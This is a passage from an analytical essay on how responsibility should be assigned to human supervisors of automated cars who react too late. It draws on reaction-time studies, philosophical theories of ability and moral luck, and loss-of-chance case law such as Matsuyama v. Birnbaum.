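How we interpret 0.83 matters for responsibility. If it is a degree of ability, each of the 17 supervisors in 100 who tried and failed to prevent the crash had a good but imperfect ability to do so. If it is the chance of being able, those 17 had no such ability on that occasion. Measuring more reaction times will not show which interpretation is right, because both predict the same failure rate.

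### How likely must success be?

Computer scientists describe abilities like these in probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic, a formal language for what agents can achieve when chance and other agents also affect the result. Mu and Najib use a version of it. Applied to the supervisor, the central formula is

⟨supervisor⟩ P≥p [◇≤k braking].

The symbol ◇≤k means "at some point within k steps". The formula is true if the supervisor has a strategy that leads to braking within k steps with probability at least p, whatever the other agents do. In Mu and Najib's version, a strategy sets the probability of each available action in each state of the system.

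A careless model would make this too easy. If braking is available as an action from the start, the supervisor has a strategy that is certain to succeed, namely to brake in the first step. A realistic model has to treat the moment when she reacts as a matter of chance, and let her choose only whether to watch. With steps of one second, an attentive supervisor who has not yet reacted does so in the next second with these probabilities:

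- First second: 0.033
- Second second: 0.304
- Third second: 0.468
- Fourth second: 0.515

The probability that she does not react in any of the four seconds is 0.967 × 0.696 × 0.532 × 0.485 = 0.17, so the probability that she does react is 0.83. The formula is therefore true for k = 4 and p = 0.8, and false for p = 0.85.

This kind of ability is demanding because it must hold "whatever the other agents do". Suppose the car is one of those agents and can leave her either 2 or 8 seconds to react. She can then guarantee a timely reaction with a probability of only 0.33. If both times were equally common, Jaster's proportion would be about 0.66. That proportion is a better measure of how often she will succeed, but the guaranteed probability better reflects what she can promise.

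Calling a supervisor "able" or "unable" to prevent the crash requires choosing a threshold p, the minimum chance of reacting in time that counts as being able. If p is 1, no supervisor is able to prevent the crash, because even with 8 seconds 1 in 100 reacts too late. If any chance above 0 is enough, a supervisor with 1 second is able to prevent it. Storrs-Fox and Jaster both think the threshold in everyday speech is vague and varies with context. Someone with a tiny chance of hitting a pigeon on a distant roof would usually be wrong to say "I can hit it", although hitting it is not impossible.

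The right p also depends on why we are asking. A lifeguard with a 3% chance of reaching a swimmer should probably still try, so a low p can be enough for a duty to try. But it would be unfair to blame her for failing to reach him just because she had that 3% chance. A designer who relies on the supervisor to protect other people should require a much higher p than we need for either the duty or the blame, because a single car model may fail thousands of times.

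For supervisors, choosing p means choosing a percentile. If watching is the best strategy, the formula with p = 0.85 is true exactly when at least 85% of attentive supervisors would react in the available time, which is the window test at the 85th percentile. It is therefore circular to defend that percentile by saying that supervisors who pass the test were "able" to prevent the crash. The choice needs a different justification, such as the seriousness of the harm or the fairness of the demand.

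### Failing to act

The ability to do otherwise may matter more to responsibility for failing to act than to responsibility for acting. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for actions they could not have avoided. In a typical example, an assassin decides to shoot someone, unaware that a neuroscientist would have made her decide to do it if she had begun to waver. She never wavers, so the neuroscientist never intervenes. Many philosophers think the assassin is responsible for her decision, even though she could not have decided otherwise.

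Such an example is harder to construct for an omission. In a case from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, John sees a child drowning and decides not to help. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. John may be to blame for deciding not to try, but it seems wrong to hold him responsible for not saving the child, because he could not have done so. Some philosophers conclude that responsibility for an omission requires the ability to do the omitted thing, even though responsibility for an action does not require the ability to do otherwise.

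A supervisor's failure to brake is an omission. Suppose she is watching a film when the car fails and leaves her half a second to brake. Almost nobody reacts that fast, so she is in John's position. She is responsible for watching the film, but not for failing to prevent the crash. If she had 8 seconds, she might be responsible for both.

Automation makes the asymmetry more important. If a driver controls her own car and runs into a van, hitting it is something she did. If the car was driving itself, it is more natural to say that she failed to stop it. Her ability to do otherwise would then be essential only in the second case, even though she reacted equally late in both. This is a reason not to let the whole verdict depend on the asymmetry.

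The asymmetry also makes investigations harder. Investigators can tell that someone was able to do something from the fact that she did it. When a supervisor fails to brake in time, they have to establish whether she could have done so, and the crash itself is poor evidence of that.

### The drugged driver

Storrs-Fox suggests in a later paper that an attentive supervisor may not need to show that she was unable to brake in time. He discusses a case, based on one by Carl Ginet, in which somebody secretly puts a reaction-slowing drug into Krishani's coffee. When a pedestrian runs in front of her car, her slowed reactions make her unable to avoid him. She seems not to be responsible for hitting him, and defenders of the Principle of Alternative Possibilities say this is because she was unable to avoid him.

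Storrs-Fox then changes the case so that the drug only makes Krishani's ability to avoid the pedestrian slightly more fallible. She could have avoided him and had only a small chance of failing, but she fails and hits him. Storrs-Fox argues that she is still not responsible. She is excused in both versions because she was "impelled" to act as she did, and people can be impelled even when they could have done otherwise.

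Storrs-Fox argues that cases like Krishani's give the principle little support, because impulsion is enough to explain them. This does not refute the principle, and he does not claim that it does. If he is right, the attentive supervisor has a good excuse, and we do not need to settle whether Austin could have holed the putt or how high p should be. Her excuse is that ordinary variation in her reaction time caused the failure, and it is equally good whether she had 2 seconds or 8.

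Storrs-Fox points out that Krishani's excuse would be far less clear if the drug had made her unable to avoid the pedestrian but she had hit him out of malice. Likewise, a supervisor cannot use her slow reflexes as an excuse if she saw the van and decided to let the car hit it, or if she reacted late because she was watching a film.

The hard case is a supervisor whose eyes are on the road but whose mind has wandered. She did not choose the lapse, so one could see it as another slip like Emma's. But Murray and Vargas's *Vigilance and Control* argues that people are sometimes culpable for what they unwittingly fail to do, because many such omissions are failures of appropriate vigilance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a related dispute about whether a person must be aware that her conduct is wrong to be blameworthy, or need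 only be capable of that awareness.

The length of the lapse seems important here. A norm of vigilance that forbade every lapse of a second or two would demand something nobody can do. But a supervisor whose mind has been elsewhere for five minutes probably had several chances to notice and refocus. Murray and Vargas's approach is convincing in her case, but much less so for a supervisor whose attention lapsed just as the van appeared.

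### Rare errors that nobody can prevent

The excuse of ordinary variation raises a problem for reasons-responsiveness theories, which are among the most popular approaches to moral responsibility. On these theories, people are responsible for an action if the psychological processes behind it can recognise and respond to reasons. The processes do not have to do so every time, since otherwise nobody could be responsible for acting badly.

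Sripada (2019), in *The fallibility paradox*, describes an agent who repeatedly performs a somewhat demanding mental task and is deeply committed to doing her best. Her psychological processes are extremely reliable, so she counts as reasons-responsive on every trial, including the few on which she inevitably errs because she is human. The reasons-responsiveness theory therefore implies that she is responsible for errors she was powerless to prevent.

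Supervisors are in much the same position. Suppose a remote supervisor watches a large fleet and faces 500 failures over her career, each leaving her 8 seconds to stop the car. She is always attentive, so she stops it in time with probability 0.99. She can expect to be too late about 5 times, and the chance that she is never too late is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. We can be almost certain before she starts the job that she will fail to prevent some crashes, however hard she tries.

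A defender of reasons-responsiveness could say that the supervisor was bound to make some errors, but that no particular error was inevitable, so she could have avoided each one and is responsible for each. The claim about inevitability is true. Someone who rolls a die 100 times will almost certainly roll a six, but no particular roll has to be a six. It doesn't follow that the supervisor could have avoided each error, because the person rolling the die can't do anything to avoid a six on any particular roll either. The supervisor was already doing her best each time, and when she failed, she wasn't doing anything differently that she could have corrected.

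Another reply is that her failure came from a different process, which was not responsive to reasons. This may be right if she had a seizure. It is less convincing if she reacted in 8.5 seconds, which looks like an ordinary result from the same right-skewed distribution as a reaction in 7.5 seconds. If we attribute the error to a separate process only because it was an error, we would have to excuse every failure, including careless ones.

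Making responsibility a matter of degree does not obviously help. Storrs-Fox suggests in his earlier paper that the more fallible someone's ability to do otherwise was, the less responsible they may be for what they did. On this view, an attentive supervisor who has 8 seconds to react would be more responsible for reacting too late than one who has 4, because her ability is less fallible, even though both did everything right. A reliable ability rules out the excuse that the task was too hard, but it does not show that the supervisor did anything wrong.

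The best reply is to accept that reasons-responsiveness is not enough for blame and to look at why each failure occurred. Impulsion can excuse the supervisor's errors one by one. The lost chance of prevention gives the same result, because it is zero for each of the 500 failures and so zero in total. But if she had been too late 20 times instead of about 5, bad luck would be a very unlikely explanation, and her employer would have good reason to ask whether she had really been watching, even though no single failure proves that she had not.

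### Tracing blame to earlier choices

Even if a supervisor could not have braked in time once the car failed, she may have been too late because of an earlier choice. Storrs-Fox gives the example of Laura, who punches Al. Ten milliseconds before her fist lands, she can no longer stop it, since a change of mind might take 200 milliseconds to affect her movements. This does not excuse her, because she could have stopped a moment earlier.

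But not every earlier moment counts. A driver who hits a pedestrian could have taken another route that morning, but nobody would blame her for not doing so. Storrs-Fox suggests that defenders of the Principle of Alternative Possibilities can ignore an earlier time if the agent could not reasonably have foreseen then that her actions would lead to the result or were sufficiently likely to.

Looking away easily passes this test, because any supervisor of a car can foresee that she will react more slowly if she isn't watching. Now suppose an attentive supervisor has accepted an overlong shift, and tiredness raises her median reaction time from 2.5 to 3.2 seconds. Her chance of braking within 4 seconds falls from 0.83 to Φ(ln(4 / 3.2) / 0.5) = 0.67. Out of 100 failures, she brakes too late in 33 instead of 17, so rest would have prevented nearly half of those 33 crashes. Her lost chance is 0.15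 if we count from when she accepted the shift, but zero if we count from when the van appears.

Whether she is to blame for losing that 0.15 depends on its size, on what she had reason to expect, and on why she acted as she did. A plausible principle is that it is wrong to do something that one has good reason to believe will greatly reduce one's chance of meeting a later obligation, unless a weightier consideration justifies it or the alternative is very burdensome. A supervisor who takes a double shift for extra money, knowing that she can barely stay awake, has little defence. One who is covering for a colleague in hospital may have a good enough reason, and one who would lose her job if she refused faces a very burdensome alternative. In that last case, much of the blame falls on the employer who set the hours.

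The supervisor may also have had no idea how tired she would be. This affects what she could foresee, but not how fast she could react. Krishani is an extreme example, because she had no reason to suspect that her coffee would slow her down.

Tracing is less useful against the 17 supervisors who were rested and attentive. The only earlier choice we could blame them for may be the decision to supervise at all. If they knew that a failure would leave them 4 seconds to react, they could have foreseen that they might be too late. But if the car would otherwise have driven with nobody watching it, taking the job raised the chance of preventing a crash from 0 to 0.83, and it would be strange to blame them for that.

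### Luck in the outcome

Suppose again that two supervisors look away with 4 seconds available, and only the first happens to brake in time. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman thinks this kind of luck can affect what people are responsible for, but not how responsible they are. On his view, only the second supervisor can be responsible for an injury, but both are equally blameworthy.

Andrew Khoury goes further and argues that such luck affects neither how responsible people are nor what they are responsible for. On his view, because the two supervisors share only what went on in their minds, both are equally responsible for choosing to look away, and neither is responsible for the injury.

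Khoury's view makes it hard to explain why, after the crash, the second supervisor owes the van's driver an apology and perhaps compensation, while the first owes him nothing. The natural explanation is that only the second is responsible for his injury. One way to keep this explanation is to distinguish responsibility for one's choices, which outcomes cannot change, from responsibility for the outcome, which depends on how much one contributed to it. The lost chance of prevention, which is the same for both supervisors, is a reasonable measure of responsibility for the choice, but the attributable fraction is more relevant to responsibility for the injury.

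An attentive supervisor who reacts too late is unlucky before she makes her choice, because her decision to brake itself comes late. In the standard examples, luck intervenes after the choice, as when an assassin fires and a bird flies into the path of the bullet. If people are responsible only for their decisions, hers still differs from that of a supervisor who decided to brake a second sooner, so ignoring the outcome does not make them equally responsible. To treat them alike, we have to add that neither chose how long she took to decide, though both chose to watch the road.

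## Whose reaction times should count

The attentive supervisor's 0.83 chance of braking within 4 seconds assumes that her reaction times follow the distribution for a group with a median of 2.5 seconds. Somebody has to decide whose reaction times belong in that group. If the right group had a median of 3.5 seconds, her chance would be Φ(ln(4 / 3.5) / 0.5) = 0.61.

That extra second changes several verdicts. Under a window test at the 75th percentile, a 4-second window is fair if the median reaction time is 2.5 seconds, so everyone who brakes too late is at fault. If the median is 3.5 seconds, the window is unfair and nobody is at fault. The table shows the effect on the other measures, assuming that looking away still makes reactions 1.6 times slower.

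| With 4 seconds available | Attentive median 2.5 s | Attentive median 3.5 s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of braking in time, watching | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Chance of braking in time, looking away | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Lost chance | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Attributable fraction | 0.65 | 0.47 |

The lost chance hardly changes, but the attributable fraction falls below one half, so in the slower group it is no longer more likely than not that watching would have prevented the crash. If the slower group's median reaction time while looking away were still 4 seconds, the lost chance would be only 0.11 and the attributable fraction 0.21.

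### One act, several risks

In *Risk and Blameworthiness by Degree*, Placani and Broadhead (2021) examine the idea that people are more blameworthy the greater the risk they culpably impose on others. On one common view, a risk is the frequency of the harm in a class of similar cases. This view faces the reference-class problem, because every case belongs to many classes, which give different frequencies.

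In one of their examples, John holds a knife to Mary's throat. Mary is 34, has haemophilia and is trained in jujitsu. The risk to her is very high if we class her with haemophiliacs, lower if we class her with women her age, and lower still if we class her with jujitsu masters. It would be absurd to say that John deserves three different amounts of blame for the same act.

The woman in the car raises the same problem. Suppose she is 68, quick for her age, and has been monitoring the car for an hour. The medians in this table are invented, and the spread is 0.5 throughout.

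| Reference class | Median | Chance of braking within 4 s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All attentive drivers | 2.5 s | 0.83 |
| Attentive drivers of her age | 2.9 s | 0.74 |
| This driver, attentive and rested | 2.3 s | 0.87 |
| This driver after an hour of monitoring | 3.5 s | 0.61 |

The philosophers Hans Reichenbach and A. J. Ayer proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Placani and Broadhead answer that two classes can be equally narrow. Drivers aged 68 and drivers who have been monitoring for an hour are both reasonable classes for this supervisor, and there may be no data on people in both. They also cite John Maynard Keynes's objection that relying on the narrowest class can make us ignore relevant facts for which we have no statistics. For example, we may know that the supervisor slept badly but not how much this slows people her age. The narrowest class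 of all contains only this driver on this occasion, and it shows only that she braked too late.

Placani and Broadhead avoid this problem by treating probability as a degree of belief, as Bayesians do. John's blameworthiness then depends on how much risk he thought he was creating. He controls whether he takes that risk, but not which classes Mary belongs to. Like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, they would not let careless beliefs excuse anyone. They would ask what a reasonable person with the same evidence would have believed. If such a person could not have known about the haemophilia, it should not affect how much we blame John.

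This works well for a supervisor who is deciding whether to look away. She should take into account tiredness that she can feel, but she cannot do the same for an undiagnosed eye condition. But the solution is incomplete, as Placani and Broadhead partly concede. If people base their beliefs on frequencies, the reference-class problem returns, and a reasonable supervisor has little besides frequencies from which to estimate her reaction time.

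Beliefs also don't determine whether watching would have prevented this crash. An undiagnosed eye condition that slows the supervisor's reactions affects the attributable fraction even if nobody knew about it. We may therefore need one reference class to judge her blameworthiness and another for her causal responsibility.

Placani and Broadhead also object to tying blame to risk. In their example, Devin wants to blind his husband and puts a chemical in his contact lens solution. They argue that Devin is equally blameworthy whether the only chemical he could find had a 10% or a 60% chance of working, though they accept that people who believe in moral luck may disagree. The objection is weak in the case of a supervisor who merely looks away, because she does not want anyone to get hurt.

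### What should excuse a slow reaction

When we assign blame, we cannot include a trait in the reference class just because it predicts slow reactions. Holding a phone may predict them as well as old age does, which gives a statistician reason to include both. But if we compared a supervisor who is holding a phone only with others holding phones, her 0.50 chance of braking in time would be normal for the class and her lost chance would be zero. The same method would excuse any kind of misconduct common enough to have its own statistics.

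A better rule is to compare the supervisor with people who share the limitations she could not reasonably have avoided, but who otherwise behave as she should have. Her age is such a limitation. Fatigue also counts if her employer imposed it, but not if she stayed up all night for fun. Distraction by her phone does not count, because she could have put it down. We can use reaction-time data to measure how much each of these slows people down, but deciding which of them excuse her requires a moral judgment about what she owed to others.

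Age may excuse a supervisor for braking late without excusing her decision to supervise. The van's driver is hurt just as badly whether the slow supervisor is 68 or 30, and someone who knows that her reactions are slow can decline to supervise. But if she would otherwise have driven an ordinary car, supervising may have been the safer choice.

Using age as a reference class can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. An employer who judged the woman in the table by her age group would expect her to brake in time 74 times in 100, although her own figure when rested is 87. The evidence on age is also mixed. Among the studies that Liang and colleagues review, Li et al. (2018) found a mean takeover time of 4.33 seconds for older drivers and 3.61 seconds for younger ones, but Körber et al. (2016) found no significant difference. A test of her own reactions would be better evidence than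 her age.

A supervisor's fatigue can excuse her and count against her employer. We should compare her with people who have also been monitoring for an hour when we judge her, because her job required it. We should compare her with a rested version of herself when we judge the employer who set her hours. In the table above, the employer's schedule lowered the chance of preventing a crash by 0.26.

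### What experiments have measured

The widest range of takeover times for individual drivers comes from handovers without an emergency. The University of Southampton reported that the 26 drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study, aged 20 to 52, took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control at a simulated 70 miles per hour. Drivers busy with another task responded more slowly, and their times varied more. None of the drivers had to hurry, so the 25.7 seconds is weak evidence of how long the same person would take to brake for a van. According to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, the researchers warned against the opposite mistake of using data from emergencies to decide how much time drivers need for ordinary handovers.

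Average takeover times also differ greatly between studies. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 520 published takeover cases, in which the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72. In Körber et al.'s experiment, traffic made more difference than age. Among drivers who were not talking on the phone, the mean was about a second longer in dense traffic than in light traffic, while the means for younger and older drivers in the same traffic differed by less than 0.2 seconds.

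These studies measured how people respond to a request to take over, but the woman in the car gets no request. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues tested failures without warning in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020). Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds, aged 20 to 32, supervised a simulated car as it drove round a bend at about 18 miles per hour. In every trial the steering developed an error. The most severe would have taken the car off the road in 2.2 seconds if nobody intervened, and the mildest in almost 20. Drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. In half the trials they also had to listen for certain letters, which slowed their reactions by about 0.2 seconds on average.

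The drivers did well, leaving the road in only 9 trials. Mole and colleagues used the results to model how often other drivers would leave the road. For errors that leave 2 seconds, the model predicts that 1.3% of drivers would do so if they were only supervising, and 4.4% if they were also doing the listening task. These rates are far lower than in the running case, where 67% of attentive supervisors with 2 seconds are too late. One likely reason is that drivers in the experiment knew errors were coming. Mole and colleagues cite an estimate that people are about a second slower when they do not expect a takeover. When they added this delay to their model, more than 75% of failures took the car out of its lane in two realistic examples, a rural bend and a motorway bend.

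### When the median is not enough

Changing only the median assumes that a difficult situation slows everyone in the same proportion. Dinparastdjadid (2020), in *Modeling Drivers’ Takeover from Conditional Automation*, tested this with 76 drivers in a simulator that reproduced the motion of a car. The drivers answered trivia questions on a tablet until the car signaled them to take over, and then had 3, 6 or 9 seconds. The events included a pedestrian, a car drifting out of its lane and a stopped vehicle that suddenly came into view.

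The conditions typically changed the 85th percentile of takeover times more than the median. The difference between the mean and the 85th percentile ranged from 0.14 to 1.76 seconds across conditions. For the stopped vehicle, the event most like the van, the mean was 2.34 seconds and the 85th percentile was 3.72.

Two groups with the same median reaction time can therefore have different chances of preventing a crash. If the attentive supervisor's median stayed at 2.5 seconds but the spread rose from 0.5 to 0.7, her chance of braking within 4 seconds would fall from 0.83 to 0.75.

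Dinparastdjadid's analysis also excluded drivers who noticed the danger and took over before the request, which gave them a negative takeover time. Excluding them makes sense in a study of how people respond to requests, but a supervisor's job is to notice failures without being asked, and these drivers did that best.

### Slow drivers and slow moments

Even if we knew the exact distribution of reaction times for a group, we would not know whether a late supervisor is generally slow or was slow only this time. Mole and colleagues studied how close drivers were to leaving the road when they took over. They attributed about 61% of the variation to differences within the same driver and about 35% to differences between drivers, with the rest due to uncertainty in the estimates. The sample was small and young, so differences between drivers in the general population may be larger.

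The running case can include both kinds of variation. Suppose that drivers' own medians vary around 2.5 seconds with a spread of 0.3, and that each driver's reactions vary around her own median with a spread of 0.4. Spreads combine as squares, and 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5², so the group as a whole has the same distribution as before. But individual drivers now have different chances of braking within 4 seconds:

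- A driver one standard deviation faster than typical has a median of 1.9 seconds and a chance of 0.97.
- A typical driver has a median of 2.5 seconds and a chance of 0.88.
- A driver one standard deviation slower than typical has a median of 3.4 seconds and a chance of 0.66.

The group's 0.83 is an average over such people. It is a sensible figure for a manufacturer that doesn't know who will buy the car, but it may be unfair to a supervisor whose own chance of reacting in time is 0.66.

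One slow reaction is weak evidence that someone is a slow driver. In this model, differences between drivers make up 0.3² / 0.5² = 36% of the variance. If all we know about an attentive supervisor is that she took 4.5 seconds, the best estimate of her personal median moves only 36% of the way from the group's median of 2.5 seconds to 4.5 on the logarithmic scale, which gives 2.5 × (4.5 / 2.5)^0.36 = 3.1 seconds. With ten recorded reactions in similar situations, their average would get a weight of 85%. A car that stores its driver's reactions could therefore make a personal reference class possible, although failures are rare and drivers might object to the surveillance.

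A personal record would still miss changes in the driver's state. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a driver's attention and perception of risk change rapidly in the first seconds after a handover. In their study of 41 drivers, a model that kept updating its estimate of the driver's state predicted more of the dangerous takeovers, and earlier, than models that did not adapt.

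### What simulators leave out

Mole and colleagues think their predictions understate the danger of silent failures on real roads. Their participants had no other traffic to deal with, practised the same task many times and had few reasons to look away from the road. But the simulator lacked motion and vehicle sounds, both of which could help a real driver notice a failure. Dinparastdjadid also suggests that simulators may exaggerate slow responses because nobody gets hurt in them.

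Data from real cars do show shorter times. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, compared with 2.72 seconds in the literature. The difference may partly reflect who was driving and why they took over, but it is large enough to decide a case. If we used these averages as medians in the running case, an attentive supervisor with 2 seconds would have a 0.87 chance of braking in time using the manufacturers' data and 0.27 using the literature's.

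The most serious omission from these experiments, for a supervisor, is probably the long wait before a failure. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers received a request every 30 to 45 seconds, and Mole and colleagues' trials lasted 15 seconds each. A real supervisor may watch a car for months before it fails. Neither experiment shows how quickly she would react then, or how an hour of uneventful monitoring would affect her median reaction time.

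### Why there may be no single distribution

So far, each group of drivers has had its own F(t), and the available time has only determined where to read the probability off that curve. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons to doubt that this works outside the laboratory.

One reason is that response times depend on how the situation unfolds. They cite a meta-analysis in which the average time to respond to a braking vehicle ahead ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds across studies. The time gap between the two vehicles when the front one began to brake explained 88% of the variance in these averages. We therefore cannot take a distribution of response times from one situation and apply it to another, and individuals in the same situation may still react differently.

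In Mole and colleagues' experiment on silent failures, drivers took about 0.64 seconds longer to take over for every additional second they had before the car would leave the road. Only 0.36 seconds of each extra second remained as additional safety margin. The next table applies the same rate to the running case, starting from a median takeover time of 2.5 seconds when 4 seconds are available.

| Available time | Chance with a fixed median of 2.5 s | Median that changes with the situation | Chance with that median |
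| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 s | 0.33 | 1.2 s | 0.84 |
| 4 s | 0.83 | 2.5 s | 0.83 |
| 8 s | 0.99 | 5.1 s | 0.82 |

The benefit of having more time disappears. This is surely too extreme, because it applies a result about steering at 18 miles per hour to braking on a motorway. Mole and colleagues' own model predicts fewer failures when drivers have more time, with 0.5% leaving the road when they have more than 4 seconds and 1.3% when they have 2. Still, a fixed F(t) probably understates the chance of reacting in time when the window is short and overstates it when the window is long. If so, a supervisor who reacts too late when given 8 seconds is less likely to have been inattentive than the earlier figures suggest.

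The other reason is that real conflicts often have no clear moment from which to measure reaction time. Engström and colleagues describe a car that approaches a junction from a side road and fails to give way. The driver on the main road could see the car long before there was any danger, so the moment it came into view is a poor starting point. On their account, which also underlies Waymo's NIEON benchmark, drivers respond when enough evidence has built up against what they expected to happen. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, add that the same event can surprise two observers to different degrees, or surprise one observer more at some times than at others.

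A supervisor expects the car to brake by itself, so her evidence of a failure is that it doesn't brake. Suppose each half second without braking multiplies the odds of a failure by 10, and she decides to brake when a failure is as likely as not. If the odds were 1 to 100 when she saw the van, she decides after 1 second. With a more reliable car, if the odds were 1 to 1,000, she decides after 1.5 seconds. Her reflexes are the same, but she is slower with the better car because she has good reason to trust it. Comparing her with supervisors of a less reliable car would therefore be unfair.

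### Waiting on purpose

The supervisor in that example chose to wait until she was fairly sure; she did not react slowly. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, found that experienced people may wait longer than beginners. They asked 27 participants to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels, and to help it once in each of four missions by marking a place for it to go. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than both intermediate and experienced participants.

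The participants' explanations suggest that this was a matter of judgment. Novices relied on obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot standing still. Experienced participants knew that it often freed itself and gave it time to do so. The robot also explored more of the tunnels after they intervened than after novices did, and the novices' help made no significant difference compared with leaving the robot alone. However, only five participants were experienced, and waiting was much less risky than it would be on a motorway because a robot stuck in a tunnel is not about to injure anyone.

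If experts wait on purpose, a standard based on their reaction times partly measures their strategy. An investigator who sees only the recorded times might mistake an expert's patience for slowness, or a novice's nervousness for skill. Ordinary variation in reaction time also doesn't excuse a deliberate wait, so someone who decided to wait has to show that waiting was reasonable.

Whether it was reasonable depends on what is at stake. A supervisor should intervene when

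odds of a failure > harm of a needless intervention / harm of failing to intervene.

If hitting the van would be 100 times as bad as braking for no reason, she should brake as soon as the odds of a failure exceed 1 to 100. In the more reliable car, the odds reach that level after half a second. If she waits until a failure is as likely as not, she waits another full second. Suppose her usual 2.5-second median already includes the reasonable wait. The extra second then leaves her 3 seconds for everything else, and her chance of preventing the crash falls from 0.83 to Φ(ln(3 / 2.5) / 0.5) = 0.64. That drop results from her decision to wait longer, so it counts towards her lost chance of prevention, even though her eyes were on the road the whole time.

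Experience can therefore count for or against a supervisor. It gives her a better idea of how often the machine recovers, which can justify waiting. But if she has learned to wait because many past delays were harmless, she may wait too long when the harm is serious. We should compare her with people who know the machine as well as she does and take the danger to others seriously, even if most of her colleagues have become complacent.

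The participants in Jiang and colleagues' study each watched a single robot. A person supervising several machines must also decide which one to watch, so she would seem slow compared with people who have only one. Suppose that a remote supervisor can watch only one car at a time, switches between them at random, and has 4 seconds to react when one fails. Her chance of preventing a crash is 0.83 if she is watching the car that fails. If she reacts to the other cars as slowly as someone who is looking away, her chance with those is 0.50. Her overall chance is then 0.66 with two cars and 0.58 with four. Nobody following the same instructions could do much better, so whoever gave her the extra cars is responsible for the drop from 0.83.

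## How courts treat a harm that might have been prevented

Choosing a reference class gives a court a probability, but the court must still reach a verdict. Suppose the van's driver sues the woman in the car, who was looking away, and the court accepts the running case's figures. The attributable fraction, the chance that watching would have prevented this crash, is 0.65 if she had 4 seconds to react and 0.27 if she had 2. The court can set a threshold probability and award full damages above it and none below, or it can award part of the damages. Either way, it must first find her at fault, so a supervisor who watched the road and braked too late would normally owe nothing.

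### More likely than not

In an ordinary negligence claim, the injured person must show that the defendant's carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. A judge who finds that it did treats the causal link as certain and awards full damages. Lord Nicholls quotes this principle from Lord Diplock in the House of Lords case *Gregg v. Scott* (2005).

Under this rule, the woman pays in full if she had 4 seconds and nothing if she had 2. The threshold is almost exactly 3 seconds of available time. The attributable fraction is 0.48 at 2.9 seconds and 0.52 at 3.1, so an extra 0.2 seconds changes what she owes from nothing to the full amount.

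Baroness Hale, another House of Lords judge, thought that the rule suits both sides. Someone who probably lost a leg through another's carelessness does not want less money because the proof falls short of certainty. A defendant who probably did not cause the loss does not want to pay for a 20% or 30% chance that he did. If a court must answer yes or no, a line at one half also gives the fewest wrong answers. When the supervisor has 4 seconds to react, 100 failures lead to 50 crashes, and holding her liable for all of them is wrong 17 times, while excusing her would be wrong 33 times. But the errors all favour the same side. If cars regularly leave the supervisor 2 seconds, every injured person loses, including those whom an attentive supervisor would have saved.

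Judges often take the shortcut of asking whether the chance of a good outcome was above one half before the negligence. In Lord Nicholls's example, a patient whose chance of recovery falls from 60% to 40% can obtain compensation, but one whose chance falls from 40% to nothing cannot. Yet the second patient has the better claim. Of 100 patients like the first, 60 do not recover, and proper treatment would have cured 20 of those 60, or a third. Of 100 like the second, none recover, and proper treatment would have cured 40.

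The shortcut can also mislead a court about supervisors. In the slower group, whose median reaction time when attentive is 3.5 seconds, a supervisor with 4 seconds to react would have had a 0.61 chance of braking in time if she had been watching. She would therefore be liable under the shortcut, even though the attributable fraction is only 0.47.

### Compensation for a lost chance

In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative of Puget Sound*, a 1983 Washington State case, an expert testified that doctors could perhaps have diagnosed a man's lung cancer about six months earlier. The delay reduced his chance of surviving for five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died within five years even with the earlier diagnosis, so his family could not show that the delay had more likely than not caused his death.

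A majority of the court nevertheless allowed the claim. The Washington Supreme Court said in a later case that the judges had disagreed about what kind of claim it was and that no opinion had won five votes. *Loss-of-chance Doctrine in Washington* explains that Justice Dore's lead opinion relaxed the test of causation, requiring only that the negligence be a substantial factor in the death, while Justice Pearson's concurring opinion put a value on the lost chance. In 2011, the court adopted Pearson's approach in *Mohr v. Grantham*, a case about a woman permanently disabled by a stroke, and extended it to patients who survive with serious injuries.

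The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court set out the reasoning in detail in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008). Kimiyoshi Matsuyama complained to his doctor of stomach trouble from 1995 onwards. The doctor knew that Matsuyama had an unusually high risk of stomach cancer but did not order the tests that found it until 1999, the year he died. The jury decided that Matsuyama had a 37.5% chance of survival when the negligence began. It valued the full loss to his family at $875,000 and awarded 37.5% of that, $328,125, along with separate damages for his pain and suffering.

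The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the verdict without lowering the standard of proof. A claimant must still show that negligence more likely than not caused an injury, but the injury can be the reduction in the patient's chances. The judges thought the traditional rule gave doctors too little incentive to take care of patients with a less than even chance. They also found it unjust to reject a claim for lack of proof when the doctor's negligence had made it impossible to know what would have happened. They denied that small chances are speculative, since good evidence can support an estimate of 49% as well as one of 51%.

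The court calculates the award by multiplying the full damages by how much the negligence reduced the chance of a better outcome. In its example, full damages for a death are $600,000 and negligence reduces the chance of survival from 45% to 15%, so the doctor pays 30%, or $180,000. For a supervisor, the equivalent is the reduction in the chance of preventing the harm. The table compares the result with an award in proportion to the attributable fraction.

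| Available time | More likely than not | *Matsuyama* formula | Attributable fraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 s | Nothing | 24% | 27% |
| 4 s | Full damages | 33% | 65% |
| 8 s | Full damages | 7% | 88% |

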